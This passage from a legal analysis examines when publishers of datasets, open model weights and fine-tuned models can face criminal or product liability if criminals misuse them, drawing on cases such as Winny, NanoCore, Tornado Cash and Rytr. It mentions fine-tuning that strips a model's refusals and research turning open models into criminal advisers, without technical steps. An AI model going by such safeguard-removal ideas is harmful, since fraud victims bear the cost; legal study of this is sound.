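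The Act makes it an offence to traffic "knowingly and with intent to defraud" in passwords or similar information that gives unauthorised access to a computer. Trafficking includes any transfer to another person, so no sale is necessary. A separate statute on access devices covers card numbers, account codes and other means of accessing an account, and it also requires intent to defraud. Its trafficking offence applies only if the defendant obtained at least $1,000 in value within a year, a condition that a free release would not normally meet. Its possession offence requires at least 15 devices.

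In February 2015 Mark Burnett, a security consultant, published ten million real usernames with their passwords so that others could study how people choose them. Fortune's *Why this security researcher just posted millions of passwords* (2015) reported that he had sampled them from collections of stolen credentials already circulating online. Researchers usually published passwords alone, but Burnett wanted to show the connection between usernames and passwords, so he released data that looked much like working login credentials.

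According to HotHardware's *Security Researcher Dumps 10 Million Passwords Online, Fears FBI Raid*, he removed identifying information before publishing and, where he could, accounts belonging to government or military staff. Some of the credentials were ten years old, and he believed most no longer worked. Even so, he published a long defence of the release along with the data. Gizmodo's *A Researcher Just Published 10 Million Real Passwords* quotes his complaint that he'd had to write something "trying to convince the FBI not to raid me".

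Burnett's fear came largely from the case of the journalist Barrett Brown. Federal prosecutors had charged Brown under the access-device statute after he shared a link to stolen data that included card details. They later dropped those charges, and he pleaded guilty to others. But Burnett points out in his essay (reposted by cyberinfocts, 2015) that the dropped charges still influenced the sentence Brown received a few weeks before the password release. He also says some journalists had stopped reporting on hacks.

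Burnett had a strong defence under the wording of the statutes. His file contained passwords and he transferred them to other people, but nothing suggests that he intended to defraud anyone. A White House proposal from the month before would have weakened the intent requirement. Motherboard's *The Man Who Published 10 Million Real Usernames and Passwords Defends Himself* reports that he was worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act but had not released the data to make a point about it. No prosecution seems to have followed.

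Other people soon had the list too. By 17 February, Miessler (2015) had said on *Take 1 Security Podcast* that he had split up the list and added it to SecLists, a public collection of material for security testers.

The same release would have been riskier in Britain. Section 3A applies to data, and the publisher need only believe that somebody is likely to use the passwords to get into an account. Burnett's best defence would have been that most of the passwords no longer worked and all were already public. In Germany, publishing passwords online can fall under section 202c, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages note. The 2009 decision's distinction between purpose and suitability would not have helped him, because it concerns programs. He would have had to argue that he was not preparing a crime and had not accepted that somebody else would commit one.

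### Why the downstream developer is the most exposed

| Offence | What counts as a tool | Crime it must serve | State of mind | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any article, including programs and data | Hacking or damaging computers | Intent, or belief that such use is likely | 2 years |
| UK, Fraud Act, section 7 | Any article, including programs and data | Any fraud | Knowledge that it is designed or adapted for fraud, or intent | 10 years |
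| Germany, section 202c | Passwords; programs whose purpose is the crime | Spying on, intercepting or tampering with data; sabotage | Expecting and accepting criminal use | 2 years |
| Germany, section 263a(3) | Programs whose purpose is the crime; passwords suited to it | Computer fraud only | Probably the same as for section 202c | 3 years |
| US, Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, password trafficking | Passwords and similar information | Unauthorised access | Intent to defraud | 1 year for a first offence |
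| US, access-device trafficking | Card numbers, account codes and the like | None listed, but the defendant must gain $1,000 in a year | Intent to defraud | 10 years |

For the phone scam in the invented case, the only realistic charge is under the Fraud Act, and only against the downstream developer among the three publishers. The American offences require a password or an account code, which neither the judgments nor the models contain, and the German offences require a different kind of crime.

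If the gang had instead used the altered model to break into computers, section 3A and section 202c would both be relevant, and the downstream developer would again be the most legally exposed. Applying these laws means identifying when an ordinary thing became a criminal tool. The lab's judgments had a research purpose and the company's model had no particular purpose, but whoever combined them chose what the result was for. The training examples, the refusals that no longer work, and whatever the developer wrote on the model's page are evidence of that choice. The developer probably also tested the model before posting it, and so could hardly claim not to know what it would do.

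The company could lose its advantage if it behaved like a downstream developer by releasing a second version without refusals and promoting it on forums where criminals trade advice. A German court could treat the marketing as proof of purpose, and a British court could infer intent. The lab would take a similar risk if it rewrote the judgments as answers to a criminal's questions, as Kim and colleagues did in their experiment, and published the rewritten set. A research purpose would still be a good defence to the British fraud charge, but the lab could no longer say that its data only described crimes.

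Withdrawing the file afterwards may not be enough to escape punishment. Germany exempts people from punishment for these offences if they voluntarily give up the plan, avert the danger they created and destroy the tools. Once others have downloaded the file, its publisher may be unable to avert the danger, though the law accepts a serious effort to do so if the danger passes for some other reason.

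### Defences for security researchers

The published text of section 3A still contains no defence for research. The British security industry has long campaigned for one, and in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they met certain safeguards.

In Germany, the 2009 decision already protects some of this work. The court said that a security company may obtain malware, even from dubious forums, to test a client's systems with the client's consent. It suggested fully documenting the procedure and the client's permission. A government draft from November 2024 would have gone further by exempting people who break into a system to find and report a security flaw. KriPoZ's *Anlage 2 Synopse* (2024), which sets the draft beside the existing law, shows that the exemption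 would also have covered intercepting data. The governing coalition collapsed that month, before the draft could become law.

The US Justice Department told federal prosecutors in May 2022 not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Because this is only a policy, a defendant can't rely on it in court and a later administration can withdraw it. Portugal added an exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025 for researchers who look for vulnerabilities in the public interest and report them promptly.

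All of these measures are meant for people who enter a computer system without permission in order to make it safer. Burnett did not enter anyone's system, and neither did the lab or the company in the invented case. A defence for finding and reporting vulnerabilities would not obviously cover publishing a password list, a dataset or model weights, so in Britain these publishers' criminal liability would still depend on what a prosecutor could prove they believed.

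## When a releaser is an accomplice to someone else's crime

German law has no tool offence for a model built for phone scams, so prosecutors there would have to charge the downstream developer in the invented case as the gang's accomplice. Accomplice liability is criminal responsibility for helping or encouraging someone else's crime. It applies to almost any crime and any kind of help, whether or not a statute mentions programs or data. But prosecutors normally have to prove that the supplier meant to help, and most people who publish a dataset or a model don't mean to help anyone commit fraud.

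### What prosecutors have to prove

Under American federal law, an accomplice faces the same maximum sentence as the main offender, which for fraud by phone or internet is usually 20 years. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) gives the fullest recent account of the test for who is an accomplice. Mexico sued American gun makers for money, but its claim depended on whether they had aided and abetted gun crimes, so the Court applied the criminal test. A helper is an accomplice only if they take an active step that furthers the crime and intend to make it easier to commit. Quoting a 1938 judgment, the Court said the helper must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about".

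Proving that a releaser helped a crime is easier than proving causation in a civil claim. The help can be slight, and it doesn't matter that the crime might have happened without it. The company in the invented case would gain little by showing that another model would have worked just as well, or that the gang would have cheated 30 of the 40 victims anyway. Prosecutors don't have to catch the gang, as long as they can show that somebody committed the fraud. But they would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the gang used the company's model, which is hard without the gang's computer.

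Prosecutors could also charge conspiracy, but that requires an agreement to commit the crime, and a publisher who never had any contact with the criminals has not made one.

The Court's standard example of a guilty supplier is Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that sold morphine to a small-town doctor. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Direct Sales sold this doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It discounted his largest orders and pressed him to buy more, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that law-breaking doctors were using it as a source. The Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction in 1943.

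### Why general awareness is usually too little

A company that gives a model to millions of strangers knows roughly as much about misuse as the social-media companies did in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Victims of an ISIS attack sued those companies under a civil antiterrorism law. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS supporters were using their platforms to recruit and raise money, but did too little to remove those users. The Supreme Court rejected the claims because the companies had treated ISIS like their billion other users and at most had "stood back and watched".

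Two years later the Court rejected Mexico's claim for similar reasons. It had little doubt that some dealers were selling guns illegally to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But an ordinary merchant does not become an accomplice just by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods. The manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico could not show that the manufacturers knew which dealers were breaking the law. Mexico also accused the manufacturers of helping crime in general, without pointing to particular sales, and the Court said that such a broad accusation requires evidence of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance".

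The company in the invented case is in a similar position, since its model reached the gang through a downstream developer and a host. The complaint that it released a model with removable safeguards resembles Mexico's objection in the gun case that criminals could deface the guns' serial numbers. The Court held that failing to prevent this did not make the manufacturers accomplices.

The comparison is imperfect because the gun industry, as the Court noted, is already highly regulated, while the release of AI models mostly is not. The Court also said it was "far from clear" whether a supplier could ever be guilty for selling on ordinary terms to a specific customer it knows is a criminal.

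Suppose the police told the company that a phone-scam gang was using its model. Leaving the model online would be a failure to act, which rarely makes anyone an accomplice. But if the company answered the gang's questions about how to make the model sound like a bank employee, it would be actively helping people it knew were criminals.

Some American states punish people who help with a crime without fully intending it. New York has a lesser offence called criminal facilitation. It covers a person who believes they are probably helping someone who intends to commit a crime, if the help is then used in a felony. This wording fits help given to a particular person much better than it fits a public release.

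Prosecutors might instead accuse a releaser of committing its own crime through recklessness. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability for generative AI, discusses Indiana's prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide after a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire and three people died. The jury acquitted Ford. Homicide law covers reckless killing, but fraud normally requires dishonesty or an intent to deceive, so being careless about other people's frauds is not fraud.

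### The Supreme Court's rulings of 2026

The Court moved copyright law in the same direction in March 2026. Sony had sued Cox, an internet provider, over its customers' music piracy. According to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, because it had neither induced the piracy nor provided a service tailored to it. Knowing that customers will infringe is not enough to prove intent.

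In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) defend the result, although they think the majority "mangles the ordinary meaning" of intent. They see more uncertainty for sites that store other people's files, because such a site may now argue that it lacked intent even after someone told it about a specific infringing file. Justice Sotomayor objected that an internet provider would escape liability even if a customer announced a plan to pirate. She agreed that Cox should win, but Sidley's *Commercial Litigation and Disputes Update* (2026) reports that she wanted to keep other theories of liability open, including aiding and abetting.

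A court trying a fraud case does not have to follow a copyright decision. If it did, the company in the hypothetical case would benefit, but the downstream developer might not, because fine-tuning a model to plan scams looks very much like tailoring.

In June the Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government find and persecute them for their religion. *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains why they lost: one of the statutes they relied on does not allow aiding-and-abetting claims, and courts cannot create new claims under the other. The decision limits who can sue under two human-rights laws. It does not change the criminal law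 of aiding and abetting, and it does not support the idea that supplying a purpose-built tool is innocent.

### Why the Backpage case succeeded and the FedEx case collapsed

Judges and juries usually have to infer intent from conduct. The Just Security guide draws three signs of intent from the American prosecutions of Backpage and FedEx. The Justice Department seized Backpage, a classified-advertising site, in 2018 and called it the internet's leading forum for prostitution ads. Prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 with delivering drugs from online pharmacies that sold them without valid prescriptions.

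| Sign of intent | Backpage | FedEx |
|---|---|---|
| How detailed the help was | Staff removed explicit wording from ads and coached advertisers on passing moderation | Carried the parcels |
| Whom it served | Gave advice that was useful only for selling illegal services | Treated the pharmacies like its other customers |
| How far the business was built around the crime | Pursued the prostitution market after Craigslist closed its adult section | Made a small part of its deliveries for online pharmacies |

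The indictment alleged that federal agencies and Congress had repeatedly warned FedEx, and that it continued to deliver for some pharmacies after learning of arrests and convictions. UPS paid $40 million to settle similar allegations, while FedEx went to trial. Judge Charles Breyer was sceptical and asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who had dealt with FedEx regularly and had never told it to stop. The prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

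FedEx is weak authority because no court ruled on whether its conduct was criminal and the Justice Department never explained the dismissal. Backpage is also an imperfect example. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more in 2023, but co-founder Michael Lacey's conviction was for money laundering. The main charges were brought under the Travel Act, which makes it a crime in itself to promote or facilitate certain illegal businesses. They were therefore not technically accomplice charges, though the guide considers the required intent similar.

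By all three signs, the company in the invented case resembles FedEx. It gave everybody the same file and gave the gang no individual help. The university lab resembles Backpage even less. The downstream developer's position is less clear. Training a model to answer a criminal's questions is detailed help, but a developer who uploads the model for free has no business plan for prosecutors to examine. They would look instead at where the developer promoted the model and who replied.

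### Winny, NanoCore and Tornado Cash

Isamu Kaneko, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, released a free file-sharing program called Winny on his website in 2002. Many people used it to swap films, music and games without permission. The police arrested him in 2004 after two users had infringed copyright with it, and in 2006 the Kyoto District Court fined him ¥1.5 million for aiding them. The Osaka High Court acquitted him in 2009, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in December 2011.

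The Supreme Court treated Winny as a neutral tool and held that a general possibility of misuse is not enough for aiding. It described two situations in which publishing such a program can be a crime:

- The publisher knows of a specific infringement that somebody is about to commit with the program, releases it anyway, and the infringement takes place.
- The program's nature, the way people are using it and the way the publisher distributes it make it highly likely that more than an exceptional few will use it to infringe. The publisher must recognise and accept this, and somebody must actually infringe.

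Winny met the objective part of the second test. Surveys from the period suggested that about 40% of the files on its network were copyrighted works shared without permission. Kaneko won because the prosecutors had not proved that he recognised and accepted misuse on that scale, and he had repeatedly told users not to exchange illegal files. One of the five judges dissented on this point.

Under the Winny test, the company in the invented case would not be liable as an accomplice if only one downloader in 100,000 were a fraudster. The downstream developer might be, because a model trained and promoted for planning scams may attract few other users. Kaneko's warnings also suggest that a licence term banning criminal use has some legal value, even though it stops hardly anyone. It is evidence of what the publisher wanted, unless the publisher's other messages contradict it.

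In the United States, Taylor Huddleston wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling a computer remotely that could also steal passwords and switch on a webcam without the owner's knowledge. He sold it for about $25 on Hack Forums, a site popular with hackers. He at first defended it as a cheap tool for lawful remote administration, and he cut off some customers whom he caught hacking. But in 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and admitted that he had intended criminals to use the program. In 2018 a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison.

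Huddleston pleaded guilty, so no court tested his defence. His case shows how American prosecutors can build a charge from a program's features and where its author sells it. Neither the lab nor the company in the invented case did anything like selling to a community of hackers.

The prosecution of Roman Storm is still unresolved. He co-founded Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, which pools people's deposits so that outsiders cannot easily tell who is withdrawing which money. Prosecutors accused him of facilitating the laundering of more than $1 billion. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on one count, concerning an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions.

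The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reported in late August that Judge Katherine Polk Failla had set the retrial for 26 April 2027. She had not yet ruled on the request for an acquittal that Storm filed in September 2025. His lawyers have also pointed her to the Cox decision. The count on which the jury convicted him carries up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports him. The two unresolved charges carry up to 40 years.

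That conviction is only indirectly relevant to someone who publishes model weights. The offence punishes running a certain kind of business, and the prosecutors argued that Storm and his partners had run and profited from a service. A releaser who uploads a file and takes no part in its later use has a good argument that they run no such business. A verdict on the money-laundering charge would be more informative, because it would show how a jury judges a developer who knows that criminals are using a dual-use tool and continues to support it.

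In the month of the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, told an industry audience that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". In the same speech, quoted in the Just Security guide, he said this was also true of contributing to an open-source project without specific intent to assist crime. He was speaking about digital assets, but added that the law is "technology neutral". His statement is reassuring for AI developers, though it mostly restates existing law and does not bind a court. The department later asked to try Storm again, so it evidently believes it can prove ill intent in some software cases.

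### Does a free research release count as aiding in Korea?

Kim and colleagues, who turned ordinary open-weight models into advisers for criminals, also considered whether people in their position could be punished. Under Article 32(1) of the Korean Penal Code, anyone who helps another person commit a crime is an accessory. Korea's Supreme Court counts intangible help as well as physical help, so advice can qualify. Kim and colleagues conclude that researchers or developers who market a model that teaches specific criminal methods could be accessories.

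However, an accessory's guilt depends on the main offender's crime. If somebody asks the model how to run a scam but never tries it, Kim and colleagues say, the people behind the model are not guilty as accessories. In the invented case, the gang carried out the scam, so that condition is met.

Kim and colleagues write about marketing and do not discuss free release for research. Someone can help a crime without being paid, so giving a model away would not be a defence by itself. The harder issue is the releaser's state of mind. Korean courts require the helper to intend to help and to intend that the main offender commit the crime, but foreseeing the crime and accepting it can be enough. If Kim and colleagues had posted their altered models, they could hardly have denied foreseeing misuse, since they had built the models to demonstrate it. A research purpose would help them argue that they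 had not accepted the misuse, but the argument would be weaker if they had posted the models on a public site when they could have shared them privately with other researchers.

In 2021, Korea's Supreme Court held that someone who continuously posts links to pirated videos for profit, knowing the videos are pirated, can be an accessory to the piracy. The court also required a real causal connection between the help and the crime. That requirement and the emphasis on profit and repetition would protect most one-off research releases. The lab in the invented case has an even stronger defence, because its redacted judgments describe crimes that courts had already made public.

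German law takes a similarly broad view of intention, but the Federal Court of Justice has limited it for everyday conduct. A supplier who knows that the customer's only aim is to commit a crime can be an accomplice. A supplier who merely thinks a crime is possible normally is not, unless the risk was so high that the supplier was knowingly helping someone evidently inclined to commit it. Under this test, a company that releases a general-purpose model to strangers would not be an accomplice. The downstream developer's position would depend largely on the model's page. If the page were headed "for phone scams", the developer would find it very hard to claim that crime was only one of many possible uses.

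### British law can punish help even if no fraud follows

In English law an ordinary accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *R v Jogee* (2016) that foreseeing a crime is evidence of intention but not the same thing. That rule protects the company in the invented case about as well as American law does.

The *Serious Crime Act 2007* goes further, with three offences of encouraging or assisting crime that a person can commit even if nobody commits the crime itself. Section 44 covers people who intend to encourage or assist a crime, and a result does not count as intended merely because it was foreseeable. Section 45 covers people who believe that a crime will be committed and that their act will help. Section 46 covers people who believe that at least one of several crimes will be committed, without knowing which. The maximum sentence is generally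 the same as for the crime itself, so ten years for fraud.

As with a tool offence, prosecutors would not need the gang's computer or any victims. They could charge the downstream developer in the invented case under section 44 on the day the model went online, using the same evidence as for the fraud-tools offence.

Sections 45 and 46 are a greater risk for the company. If millions of people have downloaded its earlier models, it may well believe that some users of the next one will commit fraud and that the model will help them. If the sections are read literally, that belief could be enough. Prosecutors would then not have to prove the stricter state of mind that the fraud-tools offence requires.

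Nobody seems to have brought such a case against the publisher of a general-purpose tool. A court would have good reasons to resist one, because the publisher has no particular fraud in mind and prosecutors have used these offences against people much closer to the criminals. In *R v Sadique* (2013), for example, the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man whose business supplied drug dealers with chemicals for diluting drugs.

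The Act also gives the company a defence if it can prove that it acted reasonably in the circumstances. The court must consider how serious the expected crime was and what purpose the company claims it had. Publishing a model for research and ordinary business should qualify, particularly if the company tested the model beforehand and recorded why it went ahead. But the company could not be certain on the day of release that a court would accept the defence.

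### The Rytr order and the supply of deceptive tools

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order a business to change what it sells, but it cannot send anyone to prison. For about a year, it had an order in force against the supplier of an AI tool under a legal theory that required much less proof of intent than accomplice liability does.

Rytr sold a package of more than 40 AI writing tools, including one labelled "Testimonial & Review" that wrote customer reviews from a few keywords and a chosen tone. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* explains that the FTC's main charge was that Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, a theory under which a business breaks the law by giving others what they need to deceive consumers. The FTC also charged that offering the tool was unfair in itself, because it was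 likely to flood the market with fake reviews. Rytr settled, and the final order, which the FTC approved in 2024 by three votes to two, barred it from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose.

Both dissenting commissioners thought the theory had become too broad. According to the National Law Review, they argued that a supplier is directly liable only if it makes a misleading representation of its own, and that the theory also needs a knowledge requirement. Without those limits, it would cover pencils, paper and word processors. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) is dated 25 September 2024, the day the FTC announced the case.

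Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman, and on 22 December 2025 the agency set the order aside. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* gives the agency's reasons: the facts alleged in the complaint did not violate the FTC Act, and the order unduly burdened AI innovation without benefiting consumers. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites the July 2025 AI Action Plan, in which the White House told the agency to review its past orders.

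Only the FTC's membership and policy had changed. No court had ruled on the complaint, so a later commission could try the theory again. Even the broad version of the theory would fit the company in the invented case poorly, because its model had no feature labelled for deception. The university lab would probably be outside the FTC's authority, since the FTC Act generally does not cover genuine non-profit bodies. A more likely target would be a business that fine-tuned the model, sold it as a tool for impersonating banks and misled its own customers about whether that was legal. That business would have made a misrepresentation of its own and known what the tool was for, and the dissenters found both elements missing in Rytr's case.

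## Claims under product liability law

Product liability is usually strict, which would suit the 40 victims in the invented case because they know nothing about how the company trained or tested its model. They would have to show that the artifact is a product, that the releaser supplied it in the course of business, that it was defective, that the defect caused their harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. A claim against the university lab would fail almost immediately because the lab published information rather than supplying a product. The company has reasonable arguments on every point, and its best is that the victims lost only money.

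### The new EU rules start on 9 December 2026

Since 1985, European product liability law has been based on a directive written for physical goods. Its replacement, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), deals expressly with software and AI. As first published, the new directive covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026" and the old one covered those placed on the market before that date, so neither covered a product launched on 9 December. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, a correction now extends the new rules to products placed on the market after 8 December.

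The release date determines which rules apply. If the company in the invented case released its model in November 2026, the old rules apply even if the gang uses it for fraud in 2028. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether those rules cover downloaded software.

A directive sets out what national law must contain, and victims then sue under that national law. Reed Smith counted three countries that had written the directive into national law by late summer 2026 (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve that had drafts. In Germany, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October, and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the Bundestag passed the implementing law that week. The German rules apply from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

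Other countries will miss the deadline. Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress when Reed Smith checked. Where a country is late, a victim generally can't enforce the directive against a private company and has to rely on existing national law. However, judges must read that law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows.

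### Is a dataset or a model a product?

Under the new directive, software is a product however the supplier delivers it, including by download. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) mention AI systems and say that their developers count as manufacturers. They also say that information is not a product, so the rules don't apply to the content of e-books and media files or to "the mere source code of software".

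The lab in the invented case is not liable under the directive, whatever other people later trained on its data, because a collection of court judgments is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. This would be true even if the lab had rewritten the judgments as answers to a criminal's questions, which would have put it at some risk under criminal law. The directive does cover files that control a machine, such as a design for a 3D printer, but a set of fraud judgments contains no such files.

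The company could try the same argument, since weights do nothing until other software runs them. The recitals refer to AI *systems*, and the EU's AI Act distinguishes a model from the system built around it. But a civil court, unlike a German criminal court, can read "software" broadly. According to the recitals, software matters because it can cause damage "through its execution", and people download a model to run it. No court has ruled on this yet, but one will probably treat the weights as software, or at least as a component, which under the directive can be intangible.

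American courts have long distinguished products from information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a guide to wild mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass. The court suggested that software might be closer to the charts. On this approach, the lab's dataset would count as information, like the contents of the book, and not as a product.

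The leading decision on AI software is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbot app for months, died by suicide. The company argued that its app was a service, not a product. The court let the product claims proceed only where they arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of an age check or a way to report problems, and characters designed to imitate human mannerisms.

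The decision came at an early stage, when the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes it as part of a trend in which courts first examined the design of social media platforms and now examine that of AI. Goldman is more doubtful, and warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may offer plaintiffs "false hope". Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google in January 2026, so no jury heard her case and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Similar claims against OpenAI, the first filed by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine in August 2025, also concern a hosted chatbot and a death. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate, would classify AI systems as products.

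*Garcia* would only partly help the scam victims. If they complained about the persuasive scripts that the altered model wrote, the company could cite the mushroom case, because the complaint would be about words. They would have a better claim if they argued that the design was defective because anyone could strip out the safeguards. That defect is closer to a missing age check, although no reported American decision seems to have applied product liability to a free download of model weights.

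In Great Britain the company would win on this point alone, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to goods and electricity. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports the view of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, that the Act typically covers AI only when it is contained in a tangible product. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law UKJT considers liability for AI harm* gives a CD-ROM as an example of such a product. The same model may therefore count as a product on a disc but not as a download, a distinction that is hard to defend.

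The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. In its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), it asked whether the definition of a product should include software. In October 2026 it provisionally proposed that the definition should cover both software and AI systems, and that a download should count as a supply. The consultation, set out on the Commission's *Product liability* page, closes on 14 January 2027, and the final report is due late that year. Parliament would then have to legislate. But Northern Ireland has to implement the EU directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

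### Did the releaser supply it in the course of business?

The directive exempts free and open-source software, but only if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a business.

The exemption covers only open software, which the recitals describe as source code shared openly under a licence that lets anyone run, copy, study, change and redistribute it. Many open-weight models come without their training code or data, so it is uncertain whether they qualify. A licence that bans criminal use helps show that the releaser didn't mean to help criminals, as the Japanese Winny case suggests, but it doesn't let people run the software for every purpose. On a strict reading, the directive could therefore deny the exemption to releasers because they prohibited fraud. A court would have good reason to avoid that result, but the wording allows the argument.

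The supply must also be non-commercial, which requires more than charging nothing. The directive covers products that a business gives away, for example in a sponsoring campaign. It also treats software as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange for it, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Posting software on an open repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market, and releases by non-profit organisations are normally outside the rules.

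The lab would therefore have a second defence even if its dataset were software, as long as it released the data on open terms and not as part of a business. A university that sold commercial licences to the same data would have a weaker claim to the exemption.

Whether the company's release counts as commercial depends on why it gave the model away. The release looks commercial if the company sells a hosted version or released the weights to attract customers to its cloud service. It would also look commercial if the company asked people for an email address before they downloaded the model and then used the addresses for marketing. A company that earns nothing from the model and published it purely as research has a better case that the release wasn't commercial, but most companies have some business reason for a release, and the directive doesn't define how closely the release must be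 connected to the business.

The same test applies to the downstream developer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer, but putting a product on the market means supplying it commercially. A developer who posts a scam model for free is therefore probably not liable under the directive, while one who sells subscriptions to it is. The downstream developer is the easiest of the three publishers to hold liable under criminal law, but may be as safe as the lab from product liability claims.

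A business that builds a free component into something it sells becomes liable for defects in that component. If a hobbyist releases a small open-source model, a software firm puts it into a paid photo-organising app, and a defect in the model makes the app delete customers' pictures, the customers can claim from the firm but not from the hobbyist. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma praise this arrangement because it protects individual developers and researchers while keeping commercial users accountable. They also propose a "duty to inquire" for anyone who deploys an open model. Deployers who ignored risks described in the model's documentation could face more liability, and riskier uses would call for more thorough checks.

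Moving liability from the releaser to the user works well if the last user is a business. In the hypothetical case the last user is a gang, so the victims would have a claim only against people they can't find.

American law also limits strict product liability to businesses. The Restatement, a summary of case law that many courts follow, applies it to those in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products. That includes firms that give products away to promote their use or some other commercial activity, so the company could not defend itself by arguing that it charged nothing, though the lab probably could.

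### Was the model defective?

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers everything relevant, including the product's design, its instructions and how people can reasonably be expected to use it. A warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe, and a product isn't defective just because a better one exists.

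The victims would argue that the public expects a model to refuse to plan frauds, and that the company knew how cheaply fine-tuning could remove its refusals. The company would answer that nothing went wrong with its model, and that criminal misuse doesn't make it defective any more than using a van in a robbery makes the van defective.

The company has the better argument here. The directive does treat some misuse as foreseeable, but its examples are a machine operator's loss of concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. A recital about proof describes foreseeable use as including "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and fraud, though predictable, is unlawful. The victims would have a stronger case if the model had coached fraudsters on request before anyone altered it, while comparable models refused.

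Victims would also get more help with evidence than claimants in most European countries are used to. Once a victim has made a plausible claim, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its internal safety tests, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court presumes that the model was defective if the company refuses, or if the model did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim need only show that a defect is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with a directive that mostly forbids national variations.

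The company could also argue that its model was safe when it was released and that a stranger's fine-tuning made it dangerous. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. But this defence does not cover a substantial modification within the "manufacturer's control", which the directive defines to include modifications that the manufacturer authorises or consents to. An open licence authorises everybody to modify the model, so a literal reading of the directive would make the company answerable for every altered copy.

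A court may well refuse to go that far. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to somebody adding a component just by making it technically possible or by failing to prohibit it. But that passage is about added components, and an open licence actually gives permission. The company would have to persuade the court that general permission to the public is not consent to this particular alteration. A licence term against criminal use would help with that argument, but it may also weaken the company's claim to the open-source exemption.

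American law recognises three kinds of defect: mistakes in manufacturing, bad design and inadequate warnings. Only design and warnings matter for a model whose copies are all identical. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. Some states ask instead whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

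The victims would need an expert to describe that alternative. The obvious candidate would be safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but the expert would have to show that they existed at release and didn't make the model much less useful. The company could also have kept material about fraud out of the training data, but bank staff and fraud investigators need a model that understands fraud. Keeping the weights on its own servers would have been safer, though the company would argue that this is a different product, not a different design of the same product.

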